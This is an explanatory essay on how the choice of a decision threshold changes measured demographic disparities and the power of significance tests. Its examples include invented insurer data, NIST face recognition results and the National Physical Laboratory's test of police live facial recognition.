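# Choosing Decision Thresholds That Pass Fairness Tests

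## What a decision threshold is and what a fairness test checks

Many decisions about people begin with a score that software assigns, such as how closely a face resembles a photograph or how likely a borrower is to repay. The system's operator picks a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system acts, for example by raising an alert or approving a loan. Operators often have to show that the system treats demographic groups alike. They commonly do this by pointing to a threshold at which a statistical test finds no significant difference between the groups.

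In April 2023 the police in London and South Wales made a claim of this kind about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of reference photographs of people the police are looking for. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces can run their algorithm at settings where there is "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The claim rests on a laboratory test. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) counted performance on that test as equitable if it did not vary significantly between groups.

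The wording is slightly garbled. Statistical significance is a property of a test result (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*), so it cannot lie "between" two groups. The police presumably meant that somebody compared how well the system worked for different groups, and that at some settings the differences were small enough, given the amount of data, that chance could explain them.

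That claim is weaker than it sounds. It leaves out which settings these are, how large the differences were, whether they were in false alerts or missed matches, and how large a difference had to be for the test to detect it. The cameras on the street may also run at other settings. And for false alerts, some passing setting always exists, because if the threshold is so high that the system never alerts to anyone, every group has a false alert rate of zero.

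### Scores and the two kinds of error

The software does not learn the threshold during training. As *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains, the threshold does not enter the prediction loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. But it defines the classifier that people encounter, so it affects both accuracy and the result of a fairness audit. A deployer can change the threshold without retraining the software, and can do the same with the system's other settings, such as the size of the watchlist or a filter that discards blurred images.

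As an example, an invented insurer uses software to score each of 2,000 claims, one per person, from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud. It investigates every claim that reaches the threshold. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 filed fraudulent claims and 900 filed honest ones. A real insurer would not know these numbers so exactly.

| Score | Group A, honest | Group A, fraudulent | Group B, honest | Group B, fraudulent |
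|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 9 | 60 | 18 | 55 |
| 60 to 79 | 36 | 25 | 54 | 25 |
| Below 60 | 855 | 15 | 828 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

With the threshold at 60, the insurer investigates 282 people, of whom 165 are fraudsters and 117 are honest people, or false positives. It misses the 35 fraudsters who score below 60, who are false negatives. With the threshold at 80, it investigates only 27 honest people but misses 85 fraudsters. Raising the threshold can only remove people from the investigated group, whether they are honest or fraudsters, so the insurer cannot reduce both kinds of error by moving it.

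*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes these trade-offs with the ROC curve, which has one point for each threshold. The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the score is a true probability and a false positive is as bad as a miss, the best threshold is one half. If a false positive is much worse, the threshold should be higher.

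Two rates summarise the errors. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants the insurer investigates, and the true positive rate is the share of fraudsters it investigates. Facial recognition has its own versions of both. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that still return a match. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that return the right person.

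The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a second live system for British policing, shows the trade-off. The laboratory used a deliberately oversized watchlist of 180,000 images. When the threshold rose from 45 to 63 on that system's own scale, false alerts fell from 48 to none, and the TPIR fell from 94% to 83%. Because of this trade-off, official guidance in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) tells forces to set the threshold "with care", to get as many true alerts as they can while keeping false ones to an acceptable number.

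### From error rates to a disparity

The rates so far combine the two groups. A disparity is a difference between groups in one of these rates, usually stated as a gap (one rate minus the other) or a ratio (one rate divided by the other). The selection rate, the share of a whole group on which the system acts, is also worth comparing because an auditor can compute it without knowing who was honest. At a threshold of 60, the insurer's figures are as follows:

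| Rate at threshold 60 | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) | Ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 130 of 1,000 = 13.0% | 152 of 1,000 = 15.2% | 2.2 points | 1.17 |
| False positive rate | 45 of 900 = 5.0% | 72 of 900 = 8.0% | 3.0 points | 1.60 |
| True positive rate | 85 of 100 = 85% | 80 of 100 = 80% | −5 points | 0.94 |

An insurer who wants to sound fair will say that the false positive rates are three percentage points apart, while a critic will say that honest people in group B are 60% more likely to face an investigation. Both figures are correct, but neither can replace the other. Some rules specify in advance whether to compare rates by difference or ratio. The four-fifths rule in American employment practice, for instance, uses a ratio of selection rates.

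The choice of rate matters at least as much. The groups look fairly similar by selection rate, but they differ more in false positive rate, which is what an honest claimant would care about. Which error counts as harm also depends on what a positive result means for the person. *Classification* notes that in hiring, where selection is desirable, a false negative denies someone an opportunity, while in predicting loan default the "positive" label is the undesirable one, and that this reversal often causes confusion. In live facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory considers false alerts more of a concern than missed identifications for the person in front of the camera, since an alert may lead an officer to approach them.

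### What the significance test adds

Even an insurer with a fair system should not expect identical rates in two groups of 900 honest people, just as two runs of 900 coin tosses will rarely give the same number of heads. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) shows formally that the measure of disparity it studies has an expected value above zero in a fair system, so zero is the wrong benchmark. (The "threshold" in that title is the largest disparity an auditor will accept, not the score at which a classifier acts.) *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead tests whether the observed disparity could plausibly have come from sampling alone.

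A significance test answers that question indirectly. It starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that honest people in both groups face the same underlying risk of an investigation. The p-value is the probability of seeing a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland and colleagues stress that the analyst should fix this cut-off before seeing the data. They also warn against the most tempting misreading, that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value can't be that probability because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis.

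At a threshold of 60, the insurer's false positive rate is 5% for one group and 8% for the other. The standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If both groups faced the same risk of a false positive, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one in a hundred such samples. The difference is statistically significant, so the insurer fails the fairness test.

At a threshold of 80, the false positive rate is 1% in group A (9 people) and 2% in group B (18 people), and the p-value is about 0.08. The insurer can truthfully say that the test finds no statistically significant difference in false positives at this threshold. But honest people in group B are investigated twice as often as those in group A, compared with 1.6 times as often at the threshold that failed the test.

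A larger ratio can pass partly because of the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, a test on a sample the size of the insurer's would have a power of about 41%, so it would miss the doubling about six times in ten. For true rates of 5% and 8%, the power would be about 73%, which is better but still not comfortable.

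So failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, that the study had too little power to detect a real effect, or that the data are ambiguous. A confidence interval gives the range of gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. At a threshold of 80, the 95% interval for the insurer's gap runs from −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, which includes both zero and a gap twice as wide as the one in the table.

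Even people who should know better often misinterpret non-significant results. *There was no difference (p = 0.079)* objects to medical researchers writing sentences like its title, because a sample with no difference at all would have given a p-value of 1. But the article then interprets the 7.9% as the probability that the observed difference is a false positive, which is one of the misreadings listed by Greenland and colleagues. Similarly, a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, restates the 2023 result behind the police claim as "no difference in performance between different population groups", which the test did not establish.

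Significance tests are still useful for fairness because they keep an auditor from faulting a system over a handful of unlucky cases. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* favours them over a fixed limit on disparity because the test adjusts to the size of each group. But a wide disparity can pass when a group is small, or when errors are rare in a group of any size, because there is little to count.

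### Choosing a threshold and choosing what to report

"Choosing a threshold that passes" can refer to three quite different acts, and arguments about fairness often go astray because people run them together.

One option is to use a single threshold for everyone, as the insurer does when it investigates all claims that score 60 or above, or all claims that score 80 or above. Two people with the same score then get the same treatment. The groups can still have different error rates, as they do here, because honest people in group B tend to score higher.

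Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. The insurer could keep 60 for group A and raise the threshold for group B until 5% of honest people in each group face an investigation. *Classification* shows that equalising both the true and the false positive rates across groups generally requires group-specific thresholds, and sometimes some random choice as well. The drawback is that the insurer would investigate someone in group A with a score of 61 but not someone in group B with the same score. Some will see that as a correction for a faulty score and others as a new unfairness.

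The insurer can also choose which threshold to report without changing how it treats anyone. It could keep investigating at 60 and publish the test result for 80. Greenland and colleagues observe that a p-value is valid only if nobody selected it for presentation because of its size, and that such selection can be the reason a p-value is large. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) classes this sort of selection within a single fairness metric as a form of p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses and presenting the convenient one. P-hackers usually want a small p-value, but someone defending a classifier wants a large one.

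A short summary can report results selectively without any bad intent. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists three thresholds at which the National Physical Laboratory considered equitability (63, 55 and 50), but gives the outcome for only two of them, stating that the differences between groups were not significant at 55 and 63. In the full report, the National Physical Laboratory found a significant difference in false alerts at 50, and with the larger of its two operational watchlists it judged the system not equitable at that threshold.

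A force could have made the 2023 statement whether it runs every camera at a setting it has tested or merely reports a convenient one. To tell which, a reader would need to know which thresholds the cameras used, and when and why someone chose them.

Three questions remain. The most basic is how moving the threshold changes a disparity and a test's power to detect it. The second is when choosing a threshold that passes a fairness test is sound and when it is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a criterion without achieving its purpose. The third is what follows for safety tests of AI models. There, too, developers set a threshold on a score, for instance to decide which requests a misuse filter blocks, and it is just as easy to read too much into a test that finds nothing.

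## How the measured disparity changes with the threshold

When the insurer raised its threshold from 60 to 80, the gap in false positive rates shrank from three percentage points to one, but the ratio grew from 1.6 to 2. The system therefore looked fairer by the gap but less fair by the ratio. These numbers are invented, but moving a threshold changes all the common measures of disparity, often in opposite directions, even if the model and the people stay the same.

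### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

Suppose two groups take an exam, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a group score within one standard deviation of its average. Suppose also that group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. The table gives the cutoff in standard deviations from group A's average.

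| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap (A minus B) | Ratio of pass rates (B to A) | Ratio of failure rates (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 0.82 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| +1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points | 0.27 | 1.02 |

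Everyone's marks stay the same in this table, and only the cutoff changes. As the exam becomes more lenient, the ratio of pass rates gets closer to 1. As it becomes stricter, the ratio of failure rates does. The gap between the pass rates peaks at just under 20 points when the cutoff is midway between the two averages, and shrinks towards zero as the cutoff moves away in either direction. At a cutoff of −2, the groups look nearly equal by pass rate, with group B passing 95% as often as group A, even though group B fails almost three times as often.

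The choice of measure largely determines which threshold counts as fair. In this example, an examiner can satisfy the four-fifths rule by passing at least 81% of group A. An examiner judged on the ratio of failure rates would instead have to fail nearly everyone, and one judged on the difference in pass rates could do either.

### Scanlan's pattern and the replies to it

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who specialises in the statistics of employment discrimination, has written about this pattern since 1987. In 2000 he summarised it as "the less prevalent a condition, the greater the disparity in experiencing the condition". By disparity he means the relative difference, and he adds that the relative difference in avoiding the condition tends to shrink as the condition becomes rarer.

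In *Statistical Literacy*, Schield gives an example in which the threshold is a poverty line. At the official US line, Black families are 3.0 times as likely as white families to be poor. If the line is halved and incomes stay the same, Black families are 3.7 times as likely to be poor. But the Black-to-white ratio for avoiding poverty moves closer to parity, from 0.76 to 0.89.

Scanlan complains that much civil rights enforcement in the US assumes the opposite, that making a bad outcome rarer will reduce the relative racial difference in suffering it. In 2015 he urged the American Statistical Association to tell the government that this is wrong. He also thinks that neither ratio is a useful guide to how different the two groups' circumstances are. He prefers to use the two pass rates to calculate how many standard deviations would separate two normal distributions with those rates. In the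 exam example this gives the correct value, 0.5, at every cutoff.

It does so because the example assumes normal distributions, and Schield objects that real scores need not follow them. Scanlan accepts that his measure has limitations. Schield raises the possibility of going back to percentage-point gaps, which would avoid the contradiction between passing and failing because the gap is the same size for both. But as the table shows, the gap also depends on the cutoff, and it is smallest where nearly everyone gets the same result.

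*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021), a medical statistics response to the same contradiction, suggests looking at both ratios and discussing any disagreement between them further. It also notes that the odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of passing, does not lead to opposite conclusions when the analyst swaps passing for failing. In the exam example, the odds ratio changes less with the cutoff than the other ratios do. It is 0.42 at a cutoff of −1, 0.45 at 0 and 0.38 at +1.

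Scanlan says "tends" because the pattern isn't guaranteed for every distribution. Schield shows that the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's falls if a stricter cutoff removes a larger share of group B's passers than of group A's. In the exam example, raising the cutoff from 0 to +1 removes 78% of group B's passers and 68% of group A's. If it removed equal shares, the ratio would not change.

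Scanlan is right that a change in a ratio is poor evidence of a fairer system when the cutoff has also moved. The rates still matter, though, because the false positive rate measures how often the system flags people it shouldn't, and knowing that the underlying distributions are half a standard deviation apart doesn't help those people.

### False positives in the upper tail

Systems that raise alerts usually operate at high thresholds, so their false positives are the few innocent people whose scores fall in the upper tail of the distribution. How the disparity changes with the threshold in this range depends on how quickly each group's tail thins out.

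With normal distributions, the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the exam scores were instead suspicion scores of innocent people, the system would flag group A 2.4 times as often as group B at a threshold of +1, 3.7 times as often at +2 and 5.8 times as often at +3. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) derive the general rule that, far out in the tail, the logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to t × ρ × Δ, where t is the threshold, ρ is how closely the score tracks what it is meant to measure and Δ is the distance between the group averages. If Δ is half a standard deviation and the score is perfect, raising the threshold by one standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about 1.65 in the limit.

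The ratio of selection rates rose as the threshold became stricter in a simulation and in two real datasets. The simulation had 20,000 people in two groups half a standard deviation apart. One dataset held about 135,000 US breast cancer patients, whom a model ranked by their predicted risk of dying within five years. The other held 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency, and its results were noisy because so few families remained in the tail. These were selection rates rather than false positive rates, but the same tail arithmetic applies to both. In the cancer data, Black patients had the higher average predicted risk, so a stricter threshold increased their relative chance of selection. Whether that is good for them depends on whether selection brings a benefit or a burden.

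Because of the ρ in the formula, a noisier score can look fairer. Noise moves the two groups' scores closer together. Halving the separation between them would lower the ratio at a threshold of +2 from 3.7 to 1.9, but that is not a good reason to choose the worse model.

Suppose the score distributions have exponential tails, so that group A's false positive rate at threshold t is a·e^(−kt) and group B's is b·e^(−kt). The ratio of B's rate to A's is b/a at every threshold, but the gap, (b − a)·e^(−kt), shrinks towards zero as t rises. If the two groups have different rates of decline, k_A and k_B, the ratio also changes with the threshold and equals (b/a)·e^((k_A − k_B)t).

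For example, the insurer's false positive rate for group A fell from 5% to 1% between thresholds of 60 and 80, and in the table it is assumed to fall by the same factor again, to 0.2%, by 100. The other rows show three possible tails for group B, and the middle one matches the insurer's actual figures at 60 and 80.

| False positive rate | Threshold 60 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
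| Group A | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Group B, if it falls as fast as A | 8% (ratio 1.6, gap 3 points) | 1.6% (ratio 1.6, gap 0.6) | 0.32% (ratio 1.6, gap 0.12) |
| Group B, if it falls more slowly | 8% (ratio 1.6, gap 3 points) | 2% (ratio 2.0, gap 1.0) | 0.5% (ratio 2.5, gap 0.3) |
| Group B, if it falls faster | 8% (ratio 1.6, gap 3 points) | 0.8% (ratio 0.8, gap −0.2) | 0.08% (ratio 0.4, gap −0.12) |

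At a threshold of 100, the gap is tiny in every row, whether the ratio has held steady, grown or reversed. So we learn very little from a deployer who reports only that the gap almost vanished at a high threshold, and a significance test at that threshold will often fail to detect a difference.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) gives a small real example in which the gap in false positive rates between groups also shrank as the threshold of a face-matching system rose. This is weak evidence about demographics, because people were grouped by the first letter of their names, but it does suggest that the gap will shrink at high thresholds however one draws the groups.

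### What NIST finds at a shared threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of face recognition algorithms. Its basic measure is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between photographs of two different people that score at or above the threshold. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that this rate is 3 in 100,000 overall, then measures the rate separately by age, sex and region of birth.

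NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the women was more than 400 times the overall rate for which NIST had set the threshold. Age and sex account for only part of the difference. In a June 2026 talk, NIST's Patrick Grother showed results for men aged 20 to 35 only (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). At one global threshold, their false match rates still ranged from about 1 in 1,550 to 1 in 24,000 depending on where they were born.

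NIST explains these differences much as in the exam example, with an algorithm's similarity scores running higher for one group than for another. This may be because the higher-scoring group was under-represented in the training images. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are good, whereas missed matches depend heavily on image quality, which suffers when, for example, dark skin is poorly lit. NIST finds that groups generally differ much more in false positives than in missed matches.

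The disparity can also be large in searches of a whole database. For one algorithm, the FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. NIST had set the threshold to give East European women an FPIR of 0.2%, which implies that roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains part of the disparity because each search had more chances to find a lookalike. Adjusting for this would still leave a ratio of around 60. NIST warns against applying such figures to other databases, and some algorithms did far better, including one whose FPIR for every group was at most three times that for East European women.

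Changing the make-up of a watchlist can change a disparity, just as changing the threshold can. NIST gives a toy example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. If women falsely match other women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, men falsely match other men at 1 in 10 million, and nobody matches across the sexes, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 20% for women and 0.8% for men. Women get 25 times as many false matches per search as men, even though they are the minority in the database.

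NIST advises operators to set the threshold to limit the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for the group with the highest rate. The other groups' rates then fall below that limit, so the groups remain unequal, and the system misses more of the people it is looking for. But this approach limits the harm to the worst-affected group, while looking for a threshold with no visible difference between groups does not.

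### Separate thresholds for each group

A shared threshold equalises false positive rates only if the same share of each group's innocent people scores above it. If one group's scores are higher throughout the range, this happens only when the threshold flags everyone or no one. If the two distributions have different shapes, the shares may be equal at some threshold, but there is no reason to expect the true positive rates to match there too, which they must for both error rates to be equal.

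Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids this problem. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed the technique in 2016 as a correction that a deployer can apply to a finished model. The deployer uses each group's scores to find the threshold that gives the desired rate. In the exam example, setting group B's cutoff half a standard deviation below group A's would equalise the pass rates, however strict the cutoffs were.

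If the insurer raised group B's threshold to equalise false positive rates, it would catch fewer of that group's fraudsters. At a threshold of 60, it already caught only 80% of them, compared with 85% in group A, so the gap in true positive rates would widen. To equalise both rates, it would need a pair of rates achievable in both groups. Because the score works better for group A, the insurer would have to deliberately do worse there, for instance by deciding some of group A's cases at random, which some people will find hard to defend as fair.

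*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes the technique easier to adjust by writing the two groups' thresholds as functions of a single number, so a deployer can move both by changing that number. It uses a different pair of functions for each of three criteria: equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

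Setting a separate threshold for each group is often impractical. NIST points out that a face recognition system usually cannot reconfigure itself for the person in the photograph. In *Decision-centric fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) consider separate thresholds straightforward when an organisation decides cases in batches, but not when cases arrive continuously and the threshold shifts with the budget. US law also forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex in hiring.

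### Parity at one threshold

Groups that pass at equal rates at one shared threshold may pass at unequal rates at others. Suppose that two groups have the same average score, but group B's scores are spread out 1.5 times as widely. If the threshold is set at the average, half of each group passes. If it is 1.5 of group A's standard deviations above the average, 7% of group A and 16% of group B pass. If it is the same distance below the average, 93% of group A and 84% of group B pass. An audit at the average would therefore find equal pass rates, even though the system favours group B at higher thresholds and group A at lower ones.

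Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, make this criticism of the usual measure of demographic parity, the requirement that a system's predictions be independent of group membership. Researchers commonly check it by taking the gap in selection rates at one threshold, or the gap in average scores. In a toy example, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person from each group passes. At 0.6, nobody from the first group passes and half of the second group does. (The paper gives that gap as 0.67, but it is 0.5.)

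The experiments show that the choice of threshold matters when evaluating methods meant to remove bias. On a standard census dataset, one such method cut the difference between men's and women's average scores by 95%, but the gap in selection rates fell only from 21.8 to 15.6 percentage points. Another method reduced that gap to 0.3 points, so it would easily have passed an audit at the chosen threshold. But the full score distributions for men and women still differed by an average of 88%, on a measure that runs from 0% to 200%, compared with 99% for the untreated model. The 88% figure varied a lot between runs, so it is not very reliable.

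Han and colleagues conclude that audits should use measures that cover the whole range of thresholds, because thresholds change in practice, as when a college admits a different number of students each year. De Vos and colleagues agree that thresholds change but consider this remedy too strict. They would require parity only across the thresholds that an organisation might use. For example, a fraud team that can investigate only the highest-scoring cases will never set its threshold near the bottom of the scale, so forcing the groups' scores to match there could make the predictions worse without changing any decision.

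Two papers from 2026 propose similar compromises for models that predict a quantity rather than a category. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* imposes parity at a finite list of thresholds, and *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* imposes it only on predictions above a given threshold. This seems a sensible way to avoid constraining predictions where parity affects nobody, but the deployer has to identify the relevant thresholds correctly. If a budget cut or policy change later moves the decision threshold outside the range covered, the parity result no longer applies.

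## Why a disparity test finds nothing when errors are rare

The insurer passed the fairness test at a threshold of 80 partly because there were so few false positives. The same can happen with any classifier as its threshold rises, and simple algebra shows how many false positives a test needs to detect a disparity.

### The algebra of rare errors

Suppose an auditor runs n trials on each of two groups. The false positive rate is p in one group and r times p in the other, so the auditor can expect np false positives in the first group and rnp in the second, a difference of (r − 1)np. When errors are rare, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value. The difference between the two counts therefore has a variance of about np + rnp, and a standard deviation of √(np(1 + r)). The test statistic, z, is the difference divided by its standard deviation:

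z ≈ (r − 1)np / √(np(1 + r)) = (r − 1)√(np / (1 + r))

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is more than 1.96 in either direction.

For any fixed ratio r, z is proportional to √(np), which approaches zero as the threshold rises. This happens even if r grows with the threshold. When r is large, z is roughly √(rnp), where rnp is the number of false positives expected in the worse-off group, and that number also approaches zero.

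In the insurer example, each group has 900 honest claimants, and we now assume that group B's false positive rate is 1.6 times group A's at every threshold. Group A has 45 false positives at a threshold of 60, nine at 80 and about two at 100. By the author's arithmetic, the corresponding p-values are 0.01, 0.26 and 0.62. The system fails the test at 60 and passes comfortably at 100, although the ratio between the groups' false positive rates is the same.

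Setting the expected z to 1.96 gives the number of false positives at which a test has only an even chance of a significant result, because the observed z falls below its expected value about half the time. An 80% chance, the usual target, requires roughly twice as many false positives. The author calculated the figures below.

| True ratio between groups | Expected false positives for an even chance (lower-rate group, higher-rate group) | Expected false positives for an 80% chance |
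|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38 and 58 | 79 and 118 |
| 2 | 12 and 23 | 24 and 47 |
| 4 | 2.1 and 8.5 | 4.4 and 17 |
| 10 | 0.5 and 5.2 | 1.1 and 11 |

The formula is rough when the counts are this small, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If two equally large groups have five false positives between them, all five will land in the same group by chance one time in 16, so even a five-to-zero split has a p-value of 0.06. With fewer than six false positives in total, no split is significant at the 0.05 level.

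A disparity test can also find nothing because a group is too small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses the term "no-power" zone for group sizes at which even the most extreme disparity could not reach significance. In one of its examples, 90% of the population receives the unfavourable decision. Even if every member of a group receives it, the group needs at least 35 members before the test finds that it has fared significantly worse.

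So the threshold at which a system "becomes fair" depends on the size of the test. Some auditors build this dependence into their definition of fairness. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) counts a product as equitable if every group's false negative rate is within a statistical margin of the overall rate. It sets the margin by bootstrapping, or resampling the test data many times to see how much the rates vary by chance. A smaller test produces a wider margin, so the same product is more likely to count as equitable. The study also uses a single margin per product, taken from the largest deviation in any group, so one small group with noisy results can widen the margin for every group.

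### Seven false alerts

The National Physical Laboratory's report on Corsight Apollo 4 is detailed enough to trace this mechanism in a real case. The laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, who each walked past the cameras about ten times, for a total of 3,988 walks. To measure false alerts, the laboratory compared the volunteers' faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match was false. The photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

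No British force had used a watchlist anywhere near that long. The laboratory explains that demographic differences may be easier to see outside the normal operating range. The algebra supports this, because a longer list produces more false alerts to count. With a list of 1,800 and a threshold of 50, the whole test would probably have produced no false alerts.

| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | FPIR, women | FPIR, men | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, white |
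|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 117 | not given | 4.31% | 1.52% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 1.68% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0.79% | 0.25% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 0.18% | 0% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The count at 40 is the author's estimate from the overall FPIR of 2.93%.)

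When the threshold rose from 40 to 55, the ratio of women's FPIR to men's changed little, from 2.8 to 2.5, but the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.57. The number of false alerts had fallen from about 117 to seven, and only three people had triggered those seven.

The laboratory compared men and women using a t-test on each person's false alert rate. With three people, the result could not have been significant. Even if all three had been women, the p-value would have been at least 0.08, by the author's calculation.

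The National Physical Laboratory more or less concedes this when it writes that, at the threshold of 55, "The number of alerts is too low to reveal demographic variation" in FPIR. Three pages later it says of 55 and 60 that "the algorithm is considered equitable at these thresholds". The statements are consistent under the laboratory's rules, which treat a non-significant difference as equitable, but the first removes most of the reason to believe the second, at least for false alerts. The official summary from Science & Technology in Policing reports the non-significant result without the warning about too few alerts. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that Pete Fussey, a British professor, had already objected that the equivalent claim about the earlier NEC system rested on seven false matches.

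The results at lower thresholds are a better guide to the disparity at 55 than the seven false alerts there. The laboratory does not publish counts by group, but they can be calculated from its averages, assuming ten walks per person. Black women were 60 of the 401 volunteers, or 15%. By this calculation, they set off 30 of the 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, 16 of the 21 at 50, five of the seven at 55 and both at 60. These counts give no sign that the disparity shrinks as the threshold rises.

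The National Physical Laboratory finds that FPIR roughly halves with every 3.5-point rise in the threshold. A test with ten times as many volunteers would have ten times as many false alerts at each threshold, so the threshold would have to rise by 3.5 × log₂(10), or about 12 points, to bring the count back to its original level. In the actual test, the difference between groups was significant at 50 but not at 55. If the ratios between groups held steady, the difference would stop being significant in the larger test somewhere between 62 and 67. With half as many volunteers, the algorithm would have passed as fair about 3.5 points lower. These figures are the author's projections, but there is no doubt that a smaller test lets an algorithm pass at a lower threshold, which is awkward because it rewards whoever commissions the smaller test.

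This matters more now that testing is about to become a legal duty. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises to require that police technologies be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race, but it sets no minimum size for such a test.

### Ten walks by one person

The seven alerts are even weaker evidence than they seem, because five of them came from one woman. At threshold 50, again assuming ten walks each, the published averages, standard errors and number of people affected are consistent only with one Black woman setting off a false alert on all ten of her walks and nine other people setting off 11 between them. She must also be the woman who set off the five alerts at 55 and the two at 60.

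Presumably somebody on the watchlist looks a lot like her. Biometrics researchers use the term "wolves" for people whose faces or fingerprints are unusually likely to match other people's. The term appears in ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard that the laboratory followed. A wolf who matches on one walk will probably match on the next, so her ten walks provide much less information than single walks by ten different people.

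The standard says that ten trials from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one trial from each of 1,000. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, a guide the laboratory published, advise testers that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts, but they still see value in repeat attempts. In their example, collecting 1,200 attempts from 200 volunteers takes the same effort as collecting one attempt from each of 240 volunteers, and a tester would be foolish to give up the 960 extra attempts just to have one attempt per person.

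Because some walks were repeats, the test was less precise than one with 3,988 independent walks. At a threshold of 55, the average TPIR was 89.3%, with a standard error (the typical chance error in an average) of 0.9 percentage points. If all the walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5. By the author's arithmetic, the test was as precise as one with about 1,200 independent walks. For false alerts at the same threshold, the equivalent is about 1,000.

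The National Physical Laboratory handled this correctly. It calculated a rate for each volunteer and compared the averages of those rates, so each person counted once however many alerts they set off. If it had treated each walk as a separate trial, the test statistic comparing women with men at a threshold of 40 would have been about 5 rather than about 3, greatly overstating the evidence. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) reports the same fault in one-to-one face matching, where intervals that ignore the dependence between trials contain the true false acceptance rate less often than they should. The problem gets worse as that rate grows.

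Good data handling cannot make up for too few volunteers. Suppose that women's FPIR really is 2.8 times men's at a threshold of 55, and that false alerts cluster in individuals about as much as they did at 40. By the author's calculation, a test would then need about 3,000 volunteers for an even chance of detecting the difference and 6,000 for an 80% chance. The laboratory says it recruited 401 because a smaller number would have reduced the test's power "at anticipated accuracy levels". That may have been enough for missed matches, which are fairly common, but it was too few for false alerts at 55.

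Since October 2024, the standard has had a separate part on measuring differences between demographic groups. That part, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), includes a section on sample size requirements and a worked example of estimating them. The laboratory's March 2026 report does not list it in its references.

### What zero false alerts prove

At a threshold of 63, nobody set off a false alert. The National Physical Laboratory records this as "No variation in FPIR" (false positive identification rate) and judges the algorithm equitable at that threshold. The observed rates were all zero, but the true rates could still differ.

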